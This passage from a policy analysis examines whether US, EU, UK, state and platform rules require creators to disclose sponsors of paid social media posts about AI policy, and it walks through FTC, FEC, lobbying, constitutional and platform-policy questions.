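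The answer also depends on what "invest" means. If the creator is urging the government to support an industry, viewers can respond by contacting Congress or changing their vote, neither of which is a purchase. The case for applying the rules would be stronger if the video told viewers to choose American chatbots over Chinese ones.

The FTC's rules therefore probably do not cover the post, so the creators probably did not break them by leaving out the sponsor's name. If the rules did apply, labeling the post only "ad" might well be inadequate, for the reason FTC staff gave Grasso.

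The rules are even less likely to apply to AI safety groups. ControlAI has no product to sell, and the SciShow episode it sponsored warned viewers about a technology instead of recommending one. The Future of Life Institute's disclosure rule for its grantees and People First's condition for paying creators may require more than the FTC could, since a contract can oblige a creator to disclose even when no federal rule does.

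### A chipmaker's post about export policy

In the third case, a chipmaker pays a creator to argue that Congress should let American companies sell advanced chips to China. No published evidence shows that Nvidia paid for the posts that took this position, so the case is hypothetical.

The sponsor here is a business, so nonprofit status is not an obstacle. It sells the product that the policy concerns and would earn more if the policy succeeded. The FTC has a stronger case here than with any other policy post considered so far. The agency could compare this post to the aspartame campaign, in which an industry paid creators to dispute official advice that threatened its sales.

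But the chipmaker's customers in China are not the creator's audience. Hardly anyone who follows a political commentator on X will buy a data-centre chip, so hiding the payment is unlikely to mislead them about a purchase. The creator is asking them to support a policy, as Consolidated Edison did in its leaflets. A post that only argues for a policy is probably outside the FTC's authority, even though the sponsor has an obvious interest in it and viewers would have good reason to want to know who is paying.

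The answer could change if the creator adds that the company makes the best and safest chips in the world. That sentence promotes a product and a company, and the surrounding argument about Congress would not automatically protect it. The FTC would still have to show that the payment mattered to people as consumers, which would be easier if the company also sold graphics cards to gamers. The Guides do not explain how to treat a post that combines policy argument with commercial promotion. A chipmaker that wanted to avoid a test case could require the creator to name it as the sponsor.

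## Do election and lobbying laws apply?

U.S. election law and federal lobbying law usually don't cover creators' paid posts about AI policy, though European Union law can. Federal law requires a "paid for by" statement, or disclaimer, on campaign commercials and many online ads, but the Federal Election Commission exempts payments to creators. Ending the exemption would make little difference to such posts, because most election rules apply only when the sponsor is a political committee or the message supports or opposes a candidate or ballot measure. A nonprofit's video about beating China in AI usually meets neither condition.

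### The exemption for paid creators

The FEC first considered the question in 2006, when it wrote disclaimer rules for the internet and decided not to cover bloggers. The Campaign Legal Center's *Petition for Rulemaking to Require Disclaimers on Paid Political Communications* (2025) reprints the reasoning. All but one of the comments on the subject opposed requiring bloggers to disclose payments from candidates. The commission agreed with a commenter who wrote that campaigns already report these payments and that it "would not be fair" to demand more of bloggers than of other people campaigns pay.

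In December 2023 the FEC updated its rules and again left creators out. The rules now cover political advertising "placed or promoted for a fee" on another person's website, device, app or advertising platform, and promotion means a payment to the website or platform itself. In its accompanying explanation, the FEC said the rules do not apply "where an individual is paid to create or share political content".

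So whether a video needs a disclaimer depends on who receives the money. A super PAC needs one if it pays Instagram $50 to show a video to more people, but not if it pays a creator $15,000 to post the same video. Priorities USA, a super PAC that supported Kamala Harris in 2024, expected to pay creators $5,000 to $15,000 per post and planned to let them decide what to reveal about the payment.

Weber (2026), in *How to Close the Federal Election Commission's Dark Money Loophole*, says the FEC regards paid creators as individuals expressing themselves, not as advertisers. That fairly describes some creators, but it fits less well when the sponsor supplies the words, as Build American AI did in its sample wording about China.

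Two Democratic commissioners, Ellen Weintraub and Shana Broussard, objected that the agency had "missed a golden opportunity". They argued that the worry about burdening amateurs was out of date because payments to influencers had become big business. They added that creators already knew how to disclose paid deals because they have to do it when they promote products such as toothpaste. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, likewise saw "no principled distinction" between paid posts and ordinary online ads.

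In October 2025 the Campaign Legal Center asked the FEC to end the exemption. It proposed extending the definition of political advertising to anything on the internet that someone is paid to create or promote, whoever receives the money. It suggested that the commission could set a minimum payment below which no disclaimer is required if it still worried about small creators.

The FEC needs four votes to adopt a rule, and it had fewer than four members when the petition arrived. It had taken no action by May 2026, according to the Miami Herald. In August, Austin (2026) reported in *Trump was reelected off a big boost from bro-podcasters* that there were still no federal disclosure rules and outside groups were still pressing for them.

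### What spending reports leave out

The FEC argued in 2006 that the public could find the payments in campaigns' own reports. Today campaigns usually pay an agency and list the agency in their reports. In 2024 the Biden and Harris campaign reported almost $4 million for "digital consulting" from Village Marketing Agency. The agency advertises its work for the campaign but, according to the Campaign Legal Center, does not appear to list its creators. The Republican National Committee reported a $350,000 "Media Buy" from Creator Grid, which connects candidates with conservative influencers. Neither entry shows which posts the money paid for.

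Even a report that named every creator would be a poor substitute for a label. A viewer would have to suspect a payment, wait for the filing deadline and then search the FEC's website, which few people will do. Nonprofits normally don't file FEC reports on issue advocacy, so the 2006 argument never applied to that kind of advocacy.

### Three proposals and one post

Suppose a nonprofit pays a lifestyle creator $5,000 for a TikTok video. In it, she says that America has to beat China in AI and that Congress should pass one national standard. She names no candidate and doesn't ask for donations. Federal election law doesn't currently require a disclaimer on the video.

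The Campaign Legal Center's petition would not change that. The underlying statute requires disclaimers on all public political advertising by a political committee. Any other sponsor needs one only if the message urges a vote for or against a candidate or asks for political contributions, or if it is a broadcast ad that names a candidate shortly before an election. The petition paraphrases the statute as if all "general public political advertising" needed a disclaimer regardless of who paid. In the statute, those words describe the medium that carries the message, so they do not extend the requirement to every political subject.

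Representative Mark Takano's PAID Act (U.S. House of Representatives, *Promoting Authenticity with Influencer Disclaimers Act*, 2026) has a different gap. It would apply whenever a "political committee" pays for someone to post content online, even if the content doesn't mention a candidate or an election. The China video would therefore have to name the super PAC Leading the Future if that group paid for it, but would not have to name Build American AI, because a nonprofit is not a political committee unless its major purpose is to influence elections. A super PAC could avoid the rule by giving money to an allied nonprofit, at least if it did not earmark the gift for particular posts.

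The PAID Act also has a smaller flaw. The committee must tell "the person to whom the disbursement is made" about the disclaimer. When an agency handles the deal, that person is the agency, and the bill does not require the agency to inform the creator. In a video, a written disclaimer would be enough if an average viewer could read it, whereas the FTC expects a spoken disclosure when a creator recommends a product aloud.

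The DISCLOSE Act, which Democrats have introduced repeatedly since 2010, would mainly require nonprofits and other groups that spend heavily on elections to report their large donors. That could reveal who funds the sponsor, which is the third of the four facts and the hardest to discover. But the requirement depends on election spending, which generally means spending on messages that support or attack a candidate, so the China video would not trigger it.

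The proposals look more useful if the sponsor or the message changes:

| Paid post | FEC rules now | Petition | PAID Act | DISCLOSE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit pays, no candidate named | No label | No label | No label | No donor report |
| Super PAC pays, no candidate named | No label | Label | Label | No new duty, since super PACs already report donors |
| Nonprofit pays, creator urges a vote for Smith | No label | Label | No label | Report of large donors |

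The other federal bills offer little more. Semafor reports that Democrats revised a 2023 bill in March 2026 to make influencers disclose payments, but only those for promoting or opposing a candidate, and that the bill has no bipartisan support. Senator Adam Schiff introduced another disclosure bill in July, but it had not received a vote by early August.

Weber argues that the FEC's exemption benefits dark-money groups, which is true when they pay for posts about candidates. Weber also thinks that rules modelled on the FTC's would have exposed the payments by Chorus, a Democratic-aligned programme whose contracts barred creators from revealing them. Unless Congress also changed the statute, those rules would have exposed only payments for posts that urged a vote, because the FEC cannot require a disclaimer on a nonprofit's issue advocacy merely by copying the FTC's definitions.

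Federal law is already stricter when the sponsor is foreign. Under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, people who try to sway American opinion on policy for a foreign government must generally register with the Justice Department and label what they distribute. A creator paid by the Chinese government to argue against chip export controls would have to label the post, while an American nonprofit can pay a creator to argue for the controls without a label.

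### Lobbying reports and tax returns

The China video is an attempt to influence Congress, so lobbying law might seem a better fit. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires organisations that employ lobbyists to report quarterly roughly how much they spent, which issues and bills they worked on, and which parts of the government they contacted. If the nonprofit employs lobbyists, its reports would show its interest in AI legislation.

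Reports filed under the Lobbying Disclosure Act would not show the video. The Act covers direct contact with officials and excludes material distributed to the public, even when that material asks people to call their representatives. Such appeals are usually called grassroots lobbying. In 2007 the Senate considered requiring paid organisers of grassroots campaigns to report their work, but voted to remove the provision from the bill. Critics feared it would burden ordinary citizens' groups, while supporters saw it as aimed at firms that manufacture public pressure for clients.

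States can require more disclosure than federal law does. Under New Mexico's rules, Elevate New Mexico and Oracle filed disclosures about Project Jupiter that named a sponsor and a consulting firm, although the dispute involved no candidate. Federal law would have produced less. But the filings did not name any creators, and they could not have warned someone at the time they were watching a video.

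The public copy of a nonprofit's tax return may list a large agency, but it doesn't list creators or donors. Since 2020, the Internal Revenue Service has not required 501(c)(4) groups such as Build American AI and Public First Action to report their donors' names to it, even confidentially.

Charities under section 501(c)(3), such as the Future of Life Institute, must report more about lobbying because the law limits how much of it they can do. For charities that choose to have their lobbying measured by spending, a message to the public generally counts as lobbying only if it refers to specific legislation, expresses a view on it and encourages people to act. A video series explaining the dangers of advanced AI would not count, nor would Megan Linke's remark about building AI in the United States if a charity had paid for it. The lobbying amount a charity reports can therefore be accurate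 and still leave out most of what it spends on creators.

### California, Texas and other states

California passed the first state law on paid political creators in 2023. If a campaign committee pays someone to support or oppose a candidate or ballot measure online, the creator must disclose the payment and name the committee in the post. The committee must tell the creator about this requirement.

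Texas followed in June 2024, when its ethics commission voted 7–0 to require disclosure from social media figures paid for political advertising. The commission was responding to a paid campaign that defended Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general, during his impeachment. Political advertising can include messages about public officers under Texas law, but the disclosure duty applies to advertising that contains express advocacy. The rule therefore might not have covered posts in the campaign that called the impeachment a witch hunt but didn't ask for anyone's vote.

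State disclosure rules also don't cover federal races. Semafor reports that opponents accused some creators of secretly taking money to support Representative Jasmine Crockett in Texas, but nobody could prove it. Crockett was running for the US Senate, so the state's disclosure rule probably didn't apply. Austin reports that New York's legislature was considering a similar requirement in August 2026 and that bills in Utah and Georgia had failed.

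None of these laws would cover the nonprofit's China video. But if a California committee paid creators to support or oppose a ballot initiative on chatbots, the creators would have to include disclaimers. The rule would not apply to paid posts about a state bill on the same subject.

A less noticed California law comes closer to covering policy advocacy. *Legislative Update* (Nakano, 2026), a report by counsel to the state's Fair Political Practices Commission, describes AB 1736, which the governor signed in July 2026. California already barred lobbyists and lobbying firms from creating a "fictitious appearance of public favor or disfavor" towards a proposed law or administrative action. AB 1736 extends the ban to the organisations that employ lobbyists.

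A company that hired creators to pose as worried local residents while the legislature considered a data-centre bill might break this rule. The rule would seem to fit the young man who called himself "Drew" and claimed to live near Dallas. It fits less well when a creator holds the opinion she was paid to express, because her support is real even if her followers misunderstand why she posted. The law does not require a label. It concerns state decisions, so it would not cover a video about what Congress should do.

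### The Steyer inquiry

Tom Steyer's campaign for governor was the first serious test of California's creator law. Campaigns in the state must itemise larger payments that their agencies pass on to others, so the filings named creators as well as firms. Semafor found payments of $25,000 to The Shade Room, a gossip account with 28 million Instagram followers, and $50,000 to Foos Gone Wild, a meme and news account. Total payments to Carlos Eduardo Espina had risen to $400,000. The Shade Room added a note to its post about Steyer six days after publishing it.

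CalMatters contacted nearly a dozen creators named in the filings, each paid between $1,500 and $10,000 for videos. Only one had labelled the video a "paid partnership". The sample is tiny, but it came from payment records rather than a search for suspicious posts, so it is better evidence about non-disclosure than most of what exists for AI campaigns. However, a creator can disclose payment without using the platform's label. Shaka Smith, who has more than 700,000 followers, opened a video for Steyer by saying "This is an ad", and his caption named the campaign as the payer. Austin reports that many of Steyer's creators disclosed.

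How Smith got the job shows why the label was useful. Before he had picked a candidate, a friend he trusted told him to look into Steyer. The campaign had also paid that friend to post about Steyer.

Kaitlyn Hennessy and Beatrice Gomberg, two creators who supported Steyer's rival Xavier Becerra, complained to the Fair Political Practices Commission. They supplied emails in which pro-Steyer creators said the campaign paid them to post three times a day and gave them little feedback on their captions. The campaign denied breaking the rules. It said it had told creators to disclose and that disclosure was their responsibility.

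The commission opened an inquiry, which was still under way in August. According to Linzer and colleagues, it later closed the case without fines. The lack of fines does not show that the creators complied, because the 2023 law exempted them from penalties. The commission could only ask a court to order a creator to add the disclaimer, which could take months and might outlast the campaign. Campaigns could be penalized, according to the Miami Herald, but Steyer's campaign had met the law's main requirement if it notified its creators, as it said it did. LAist reported that the law's lack of real penalties was intentional. Publicity worked faster, since some creators added disclosures after the complaints.

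### California adds fines

The legislature fixed the problem by passing AB 1130, 79–0 in the Assembly and 40–0 in the Senate, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 19 September 2026. Regulators can now fine a creator up to $5,000 per violation or refer the matter to law enforcement as a possible misdemeanour, according to Political Wire's *Newsom Signs Influencer Disclosure Law* (2026). CalMatters' *AB 1130* (2026), a summary of the bill, adds that the creator and the committee are jointly liable for civil and administrative penalties, so a campaign can no longer answer a complaint by saying that disclosure was the creator's job.

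Committees must also warn creators about the penalties and label the payments in their spending reports as payments for third-party posts. The label would make the records much easier to search, because a reporter would not have to guess what "strategic advice" meant.

Nakano's calendar lists 1 January as the date new statutes take effect, so the fines probably came too late for the November 2026 election. Espina's defence that the money was for advice may also still hold under the new law, which applies to people a committee pays to post. A campaign could describe future deals as consulting, though regulators could still examine what the consultant actually did.

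Stan (2026) stresses in *California will fine paid political posts $5,000* that the state's disclosure rule applies only when a campaign committee pays for a post. AB 1130 strengthens enforcement of that rule, which still doesn't cover the AI groups' issue posts. If Build American AI had paid Espina the $400,000 for videos about state AI laws, the rule would not have required Espina to disclose the payment.

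Dustin Torreverde, who makes videos in Southern California and has never taken campaign money, favours openness but does not welcome fines. He told Austin that small creators would struggle if they had to hire lawyers. Joint liability partly addresses this concern because it gives the better-funded party a reason to get the label right.

### How Europe covers legislation

The European Union defines political advertising much more broadly. *Mapping Compliance* (Sekwenz and Gsenger, 2025) lists Regulation 2024/900, on the transparency and targeting of political advertising, among the main EU rules for online campaigning. Most of the regulation has applied since October 2025. It covers paid messages that are likely, and designed, to influence an election, a referendum, voting behaviour or "a legislative or regulatory process". An advertisement about a bill can therefore be political even if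 it mentions no politician.

The label must identify the message as a political advertisement, and name the sponsor, any body that ultimately controls the sponsor, and the election or legislative process concerned. A linked notice gives more details, including how much was paid and whether the money came from public or private sources, inside or outside the EU. Opinions that people express in a personal capacity are not political advertising, and editorial content is not either unless a third party has paid for it.

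The regulation would very probably apply if the nonprofit paid a Spanish creator to tell her followers that Europe is losing to China in AI and that the European Parliament should vote to weaken the AI Act. Her viewers would learn the first two of the four facts and something about the third, because the label must name any parent organisation that controls the sponsor. The notice would not have to list ordinary donors, and it would not show whether the nonprofit had written the script.

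If she said only that Europe should build more of its own AI, the answer would be less certain. Regulators would have to consider the wording, timing, audience and sponsor's aims to decide whether the video was designed to influence a particular process. They might decide that it was if it appeared a week before a vote on the AI Act, but treat it as general commentary if no vote was near. Sekwenz and Gsenger cite influencer content as an example of how hard it is to decide what counts as political advertising. They also warn that platforms can mistake ordinary ads, such as a building company's, for political ones. A company advertising jobs at a future data centre could easily run into that problem.

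The breadth of the rules led some large platforms to stop selling political ads in the EU, which also affects charities and small campaigns that would have complied. A sponsor that pays a creator directly does not need to buy an ad from a platform, so the withdrawal could make creators more attractive to sponsors.

### Britain's digital imprints

The United Kingdom requires digital political material to carry an imprint, a statement giving the name and address of the promoter and of anyone on whose behalf the material is published. The rules came into force in November 2023 under the Elections Act 2022. For paid material, they apply all year and to any sponsor, including those not registered as campaigners. The imprint must normally be part of the material itself. Paying a creator to publish a political advertisement appears to count in the same way as paying a platform.

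But the material must aim to influence support for a party, a candidate, an elected office-holder or a side in a referendum. A video urging Parliament to regulate superintelligent AI, or to leave AI companies alone, would not need an imprint on that ground. It would need one if it told viewers to vote out an MP who disagreed. British law covers private sponsors better than the PAID Act, which applies only to political committees, but it covers policy advocacy less well than EU law does.

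### What the US Constitution allows

The First Amendment does not forbid disclosure laws, but if Congress copied the European rule, courts would ask whether it serves an important public interest and whether it demands more than that interest justifies.

The argument for disclosure is that it helps the audience judge the source. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld the reporting of campaign money partly because it helps voters place candidates on the political spectrum and see whose interests they may serve. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), eight of the nine justices upheld disclaimers for a nonprofit's ads about its film on Hillary Clinton, even though some of the ads lasted only ten seconds and did not tell viewers how to vote. The court reasoned that a disclaimer may burden speech but does not prevent it.

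*Buckley* is also one reason the law is so narrow today. The court read the reporting duty for individuals and groups other than political committees as covering only express advocacy, so that it would not reach ordinary political discussion. In *Citizens United*, the court declined to limit all disclosure requirements to express advocacy, but the ads in that case named a candidate close to an election. Neither decision settles whether the government may require a label on a paid argument about AI regulation.

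*United States v. Harriss* (1954) gives supporters of a broader law some help. The Supreme Court upheld a duty on paid lobbyists to report who hired them and how much they received, because members of Congress need to know who is behind the pressure on them. The Court first read the law narrowly, as covering direct communication with Congress, but accepted that this could include a letter-writing campaign that a lobbyist had artificially stimulated. A creator who asks followers to contact Congress with a sponsor's message is doing something similar, but one who only praises American AI is not.

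Opponents of compelled disclosure can cite *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), in which the Supreme Court held that Ohio could not punish Margaret McIntyre for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. Anonymous argument has a long history in the United States, and someone with an unpopular view may have good reason to fear a boss or a neighbour. But McIntyre was giving her own opinion, unpaid. A paid creator is rarely anonymous, while the sponsor is hidden, and the audience is less likely to suspect a sponsor when the speaker is familiar.

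Two cases about paid speakers are more relevant to creators, although writers on the FEC exemption seldom mention them. In one, *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina law that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors what share of past gifts had reached charities. It added that the state could still require fundraisers to reveal that they were professionals. By the same reasoning, a law could probably require a creator to say "I was paid for this", but a law requiring her to recite the terms of her contract in the video would be more likely to be struck down.

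In *Buckley v. American Constitutional Law Foundation* (1999), the Supreme Court struck down Colorado rules that required people collecting signatures for ballot initiatives to wear name badges and required the initiatives' backers to report what they paid each collector. The Court saw much more value in telling voters who was financing an initiative, and how much they spent in total, than in listing each paid worker. A public register of every creator who accepted $30 for a post might fail for the same reason, even though journalists would find it very useful. A label naming the sponsor would be easier to defend.

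Disclosing donors raises a separate problem because it affects people who have not spoken. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from obtaining the civil rights group's membership list, since exposure had already cost members their jobs and brought threats of violence. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), it struck down California's demand that charities give the state the names of their major donors, even in confidence, because the state hardly used most of the lists it collected. The ruling protects a billionaire who invests in AI companies as well as an AI company's employee who gives quietly to a group that wants to slow the company down.

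Disclosure poses a different risk to an investment firm that gives $50 million than it did to NAACP members in Alabama in the 1950s, and a law could reflect that by covering only very large gifts. Lower courts have allowed some rules of this kind in elections. In 2023 a federal appeals court refused to block a San Francisco ordinance that requires certain ballot-measure ads to list the major donors to the committee's top contributors. But the public has a more direct interest in knowing the donors when it votes on a measure itself than when Congress makes the decision, so in a dispute before Congress a court might find that the sponsor's name is enough.

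A federal law on paid policy posts would therefore be most likely to survive a court challenge if it applied only to payments above a set amount, covered posts about identifiable legislation, and required the creator to name the sponsor. Under such a law, viewers of the China video would learn the nonprofit's name but would still have to find out for themselves who funded it.

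## What do the platforms require?

Platforms can demand more than the law does, because creators accept a platform's terms when they open an account. TikTok bans all paid political content, including paid arguments about AI policy. X appears to ban at least some paid political content. YouTube allows it if the creator labels it. Meta has allowed it on Facebook and Instagram on the same condition, under a rule announced in 2020, and only Meta has a label that names the sponsor.

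| | TikTok | Facebook and Instagram | YouTube | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a sponsor pay a creator for political content? | No | Yes, for US campaigns and groups | Yes, with restrictions | No, if it is "for commercial purposes" |
| Must the creator label it? | A label does not make it acceptable | Yes | Yes | Yes, for any paid partnership |
| Does the label name the sponsor? | No | Yes | No | No |
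| Does the post enter a public ad archive? | Only where the law requires it | Not the political ad archive | No, but anyone can search for declared videos | None announced |
| Does "political" include AI policy? | Yes, if the post argues for or against a proposal | Probably, as a "social issue" | Only if an officeholder, candidate, party or ballot measure features | Probably |
| Date of the rules | October 2025 | February 2020 (political posts), April 2026 (tagging) | November 2026; political definition, March 2026 | March 2026 |

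### Buying an ad and buying a post

Meta sells the ads on Facebook, so it can set conditions before a nonprofit's ad runs. Under Meta's *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics*, as it stood in November 2026, an American advertiser must get Meta's authorisation and include a verified "Paid for by" line. According to Meta's *Introduction to the Advertising Standards*, Meta keeps the ad in its public Ad Library for seven years, with a cost range, information about who saw it and the names of those responsible. If Meta catches a political ad running without the line, it stops the ad but still adds it to the library.

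When a nonprofit pays a creator instead of buying an ad, Meta sells nothing. In February 2020 Facebook began letting American campaigns and political groups use its paid-partnership tool. Axios' *Facebook says political candidates can use paid memes* (2020) reported that the company earned no money from such posts and that sponsors could not target them at particular users. Reuters' *Facebook allows US political candidates to run sponsored content* (2020) reported that Facebook would not list the posts in its ad library.

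A sponsor can also pay the platform to show a creator's post to more people. The promoted version is an ad, and the platform's advertising rules apply to it. A sponsor that is happy with the creator's existing audience doesn't need to pay for promotion.

Build American AI has both bought ads from platforms and sponsored posts by creators. Transformer could estimate what the group spent on its sign-up ads because Google and Meta publish data on ads they sell. No comparable figures exist for the sponsored Instagram posts by Megan Linke and Uche Madson, although these may have reached people who would have scrolled past an ad.

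Some platforms offer limited ways to find paid posts. TikTok's branded content policy, dated November 2023, allows it to add a creator's paid post to its Commercial Content Library "where required by law". YouTube's *Add branded content restrictions & disclosure labels* includes a link for finding videos whose creators have declared a deal. A reporter could use it to look for sponsored videos about AI, but would find only those that creators had disclosed. According to CADE Project, platform libraries in general miss many paid political posts because creators disclose with a hashtag or not at all.

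### Which posts about AI the rules cover

TikTok's *Politics, Governments, and Elections*, updated in October 2025, bars paid advocacy for or against "legislative, judicial, or executive outcomes, processes, or policy proposals". The rule applies to creators as well as to ads that TikTok sells. Creators therefore break it if they are paid to post a TikTok video asking Congress for one national AI standard or calling for a ban on superintelligence.

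SM4's sample wording for a TikTok video about China is harder to classify because it proposed no law, but a moderator could read it as support for government policy on China. TikTok also bars political action committees, and anyone acting on their behalf, from all advertising, so Leading the Future could not pay a TikTok creator even for a video about planning meals with a chatbot. TikTok would have to decide whether Build American AI acts on the super PAC's behalf.

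The Future of Life Institute's grants raise a similar problem. One of its suggested projects, a TikTok account for daily AI news, is not advocacy, but a video on that account urging viewers to support a bill would be. If the grantee disclosed the grant in that video, as the institute's rule requires, TikTok might use the disclosure as evidence for removing it. The grantee could reply that TikTok's 2023 policy defines branded content as promoting "a third party brand or its products or services", and that a video made under a grant with no script does not promote a brand.

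Meta's rule is more useful to viewers. *Create Branded Content*, updated in April 2026, defines branded content as anything that features or is influenced by a "brand partner" in return for something of value, and requires the creator to tag that partner. On Instagram, according to Nichols and Spencer, the tag reads "Paid partnership with" followed by a name. A correct tag on Linke's and Madson's posts would have named Build American AI, so the posts probably fell short of Meta's standard even if they complied with federal law. Meta may not regard a nonprofit as a brand partner, but its 2020 decision to open its branded content tool to political groups suggests that it does.

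Meta's advertising rules also cover "any social issue", not only elections. Its U.S. list of these issues has included the economy as one category and security and foreign policy as another. An argument about beating China in AI could fall under either.

YouTube uses a narrower definition. It rewrote its branded content policy on 3 September 2026, and PPC Land's *YouTube will label brand deals that creators fail to disclose* reports that political content is now in a restricted category with alcohol and gambling. Creators must check that the sponsor has Google's certification where Google requires it. Google's *Political content*, as it stood in March 2026, requires verification for US ads that feature a federal or state officeholder or candidate, a political party, or a measure that has qualified for the ballot. A video in which Representative Brian Mast promotes his chip export bill would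 meet this definition, but one that only calls for a ban on superintelligence would not.

ControlAI's sponsorship of SciShow would therefore need only YouTube's ordinary label, which shows that a video includes paid promotion but not who paid for it. The label is the same for a one-minute segment as for an episode devoted to the sponsor's cause. YouTube's guidance for viewers, *Watching videos with branded content, sponsorships & endorsements*, describes a sponsorship as a video financed at least partly by "a company", so someone who looked up the label on a video funded by a nonprofit could easily conclude that a business had paid for it. In May 2026, YouTube's guidance for creators, *Add paid product placements, sponsorships & endorsements*, still used the broader term "third party".

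X introduced a "Paid Partnership" label on 1 March 2026. EMARKETER's *X adds paid partnership labels for creators* describes X as the last major platform to add one, nine years after Instagram. According to Social Media Today, creators switch on a small marker instead of adding wording such as "#ad", as X had previously asked. HODL FM's summary of the accompanying policy says it bars paid partnerships involving political and social issue content "for commercial purposes".

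That last phrase makes the scope of the ban uncertain. If a chipmaker pays a creator to argue against export controls, the purpose looks commercial. But a nonprofit, the kind of sponsor that is hardest to trace, could claim an exemption by saying that its purpose is purely political. AI legislation almost certainly counts as political, since X's *Cause-based advertising FAQs* list legislation and regulation as political content for ads that X sells. The Urban Legend campaigns on X continued until November 2026. If the creators were paid, most of their posts after 1 March broke the labelling rule, and some may also have broken the ban.

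### How TikTok's ban rewards concealment

Suppose two creators each accept $5,000 for a TikTok video opposing a state AI bill. Both videos break TikTok's ban on paid political content. The first creator turns on TikTok's disclosure setting, which labels the video as paid and gives TikTok the information it needs to remove it. The second creator breaks the disclosure rule too by leaving the setting off, but her video looks like the unpaid political posts that TikTok allows, so TikTok has to discover the payment before it can act.

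Katie Porter's campaign in the 2026 race for governor of California paid 12 influencers a total of $139,500, according to *Political campaigns are quietly paying influencers to support candidates*, an August New York Times report in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Three of the paid TikTok posts contained no disclosure. For seven others, viewers could find the disclosure only by opening a hidden section for comments that TikTok had flagged "as potentially offensive or disturbing".

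Sander Jennings, a Florida influencer who received $22,000, said he and the campaign had agreed to put the disclosures in the comments to get around TikTok's practice of removing paid political posts. He said he did not know why they ended up in the hidden section. Porter said the campaign had reviewed everything it paid for and had complied with the law.

Jennings's account is good evidence of the incentive, because he had little to gain by admitting that he was avoiding a platform's rule. It also shows that there is an option between open disclosure and silence. He and the campaign looked for a place to disclose the payment without alerting TikTok, and viewers will also miss a disclosure in almost any such place.

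California law required a disclosure on these posts, but TikTok banned them. A creator could comply with both only by turning down the work or posting on another platform. The California law doesn't cover a nonprofit's video about AI regulation, so a creator who posts one on TikTok has a reason to hide the payment and usually no legal duty to disclose it.

Some sponsors decide in advance that posts will not carry a platform's paid partnership label. In June 2026 the marketing agency Activate HQ offered Kendall Boyle, a TikTok creator in Michigan with over 21,000 followers, paid work making videos about the rising cost of living. When Boyle asked who was paying, the agency named Majority Forward, a dark-money group linked to a Democratic super PAC. The agency's emails said that "the paid partnership label will not be included in any posts" and that the creator would not mention the group.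 Boyle found this off-putting. Majority Forward replied that the wording explained what the Federal Election Commission requires, and that it had fully complied with those rules.

The group may well be right about federal election law, but TikTok has its own rules, and breaking them puts the creator's account at risk rather than the sponsor's. Linzer and colleagues add that not every creator knows about the ban. A creator who relied on the agency's email could have thought no label was necessary anywhere.

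There is a case for the ban. TikTok (2019) justified it by saying that paid political ads do not suit an app with a "light-hearted and irreverent feeling". It also stops sponsors from openly buying political reach, and some creators who depend on their accounts presumably refuse political work because of it. Nobody can say how much paid advocacy the ban prevents, because those refusals can't be observed. Stricter policing would carry its own risk, because platforms could remove innocent posts by people who merely agree with one another, as Linzer and colleagues warn. This is a real danger when allies on each side of the AI dispute share talking points.

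### After Meta and Google left the EU market

Google stopped running political ads in the European Union in September 2025, and Meta followed in October, when most of the EU's new regulation on political advertising took effect. Meta blamed "unworkable requirements" and said that people and candidates could still post about politics. Its ban also covers ads about social issues, so a campaign about the EU's AI Act can no longer buy ads on Facebook or Instagram in the EU.

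The best evidence of what happened next comes from Hungary before its April 2026 election. *Hungary’s Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2026), a report by the civil liberties group Liberties, found that paid political content continued but became harder to trace. Three Facebook pages that presented themselves as lifestyle, entertainment or regional news outlets ran 1,257 ads with videos featuring the justice minister, Bence Tuzson. Meta classified 45 of the ads as political. Pages affiliated with the governing party, Fidesz, ran 456 ads in the six weeks to 11 February. Meta had classified 31% of these as political by 13 February and 71% three days later. By then, many had already reached voters.

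An ad that Meta does not classify as political includes no information about spending or targeting. Google closed its archive of past political ads in the EU, which made checking even harder. It also deletes ads from its public records after stopping them, so researchers have to find violations while the ads are running. On TikTok, a Fidesz candidate's campaign video was able to run as a paid promotion because it went through the account of a civil association the candidate had founded. It reached more than 200,000 users.

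Most of this evidence concerns ads bought from platforms, and it does not show that sponsors moved their money to creators. Pro-government influencers were already established in Hungarian campaigning. Several travelled with the prime minister to an EU summit in December 2025 and posted material that matched the government's message. Liberties points out that such posts would not appear in the EU's planned advertising archive, even if the influencers admitted receiving money or free travel, because no one pays the platform.

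Much like TikTok, YouTube gives creators in Europe an incentive not to disclose political sponsorship. Since 10 October 2025, creators must tick a box if a sponsored video is political under EU law, a category that includes attempts to influence legislation. YouTube then makes the video unavailable throughout the EU, although the law allows such videos if they are labelled. A Spanish creator paid to argue that the European Parliament should weaken the AI Act would lose nearly all of her Spanish viewers by ticking the box.

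### What is known about enforcement

YouTube publishes the most detailed penalties. As of May 2026, it removes an offending video and warns a first-time offender. A second breach of the same policy within 90 days brings a strike, and YouTube terminates a channel after three strikes. In September it announced that software would start detecting undeclared deals "in the coming months" and might add the label itself. A creator who thinks the label is wrong may be able to certify that the video contains no branded content.

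PPC Land notes that YouTube has not explained what the software looks for. A sponsorship deal leaves no digital watermark like the one an AI-made video can contain. Paid policy videos will probably be the hardest to detect, since they may show no product and resemble unpaid opinion. Still, adding a label creates better incentives than removing the video. An American creator who declares a deal on YouTube gets the same label that the software would have added, and the video stays online.

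X can require a creator to delete a post, temporarily stop the account from posting, or suspend it after repeated violations. Anyone can report a suspected breach, even without an X account. According to EMARKETER, X enforced its disclosure rule inconsistently until March 2026. There is little evidence yet about how it enforces the new rule.

The evidence that TikTok removes labelled political posts comes mainly from people trying to avoid removal. CADE Project reports that some creators avoid disclosure tools because the tools can trigger automated enforcement against political ads. It is less clear whether TikTok looks for unlabelled deals. In 2021 the Mozilla Foundation found no sign that TikTok actively monitored influencer advertising, but its practice may have changed.

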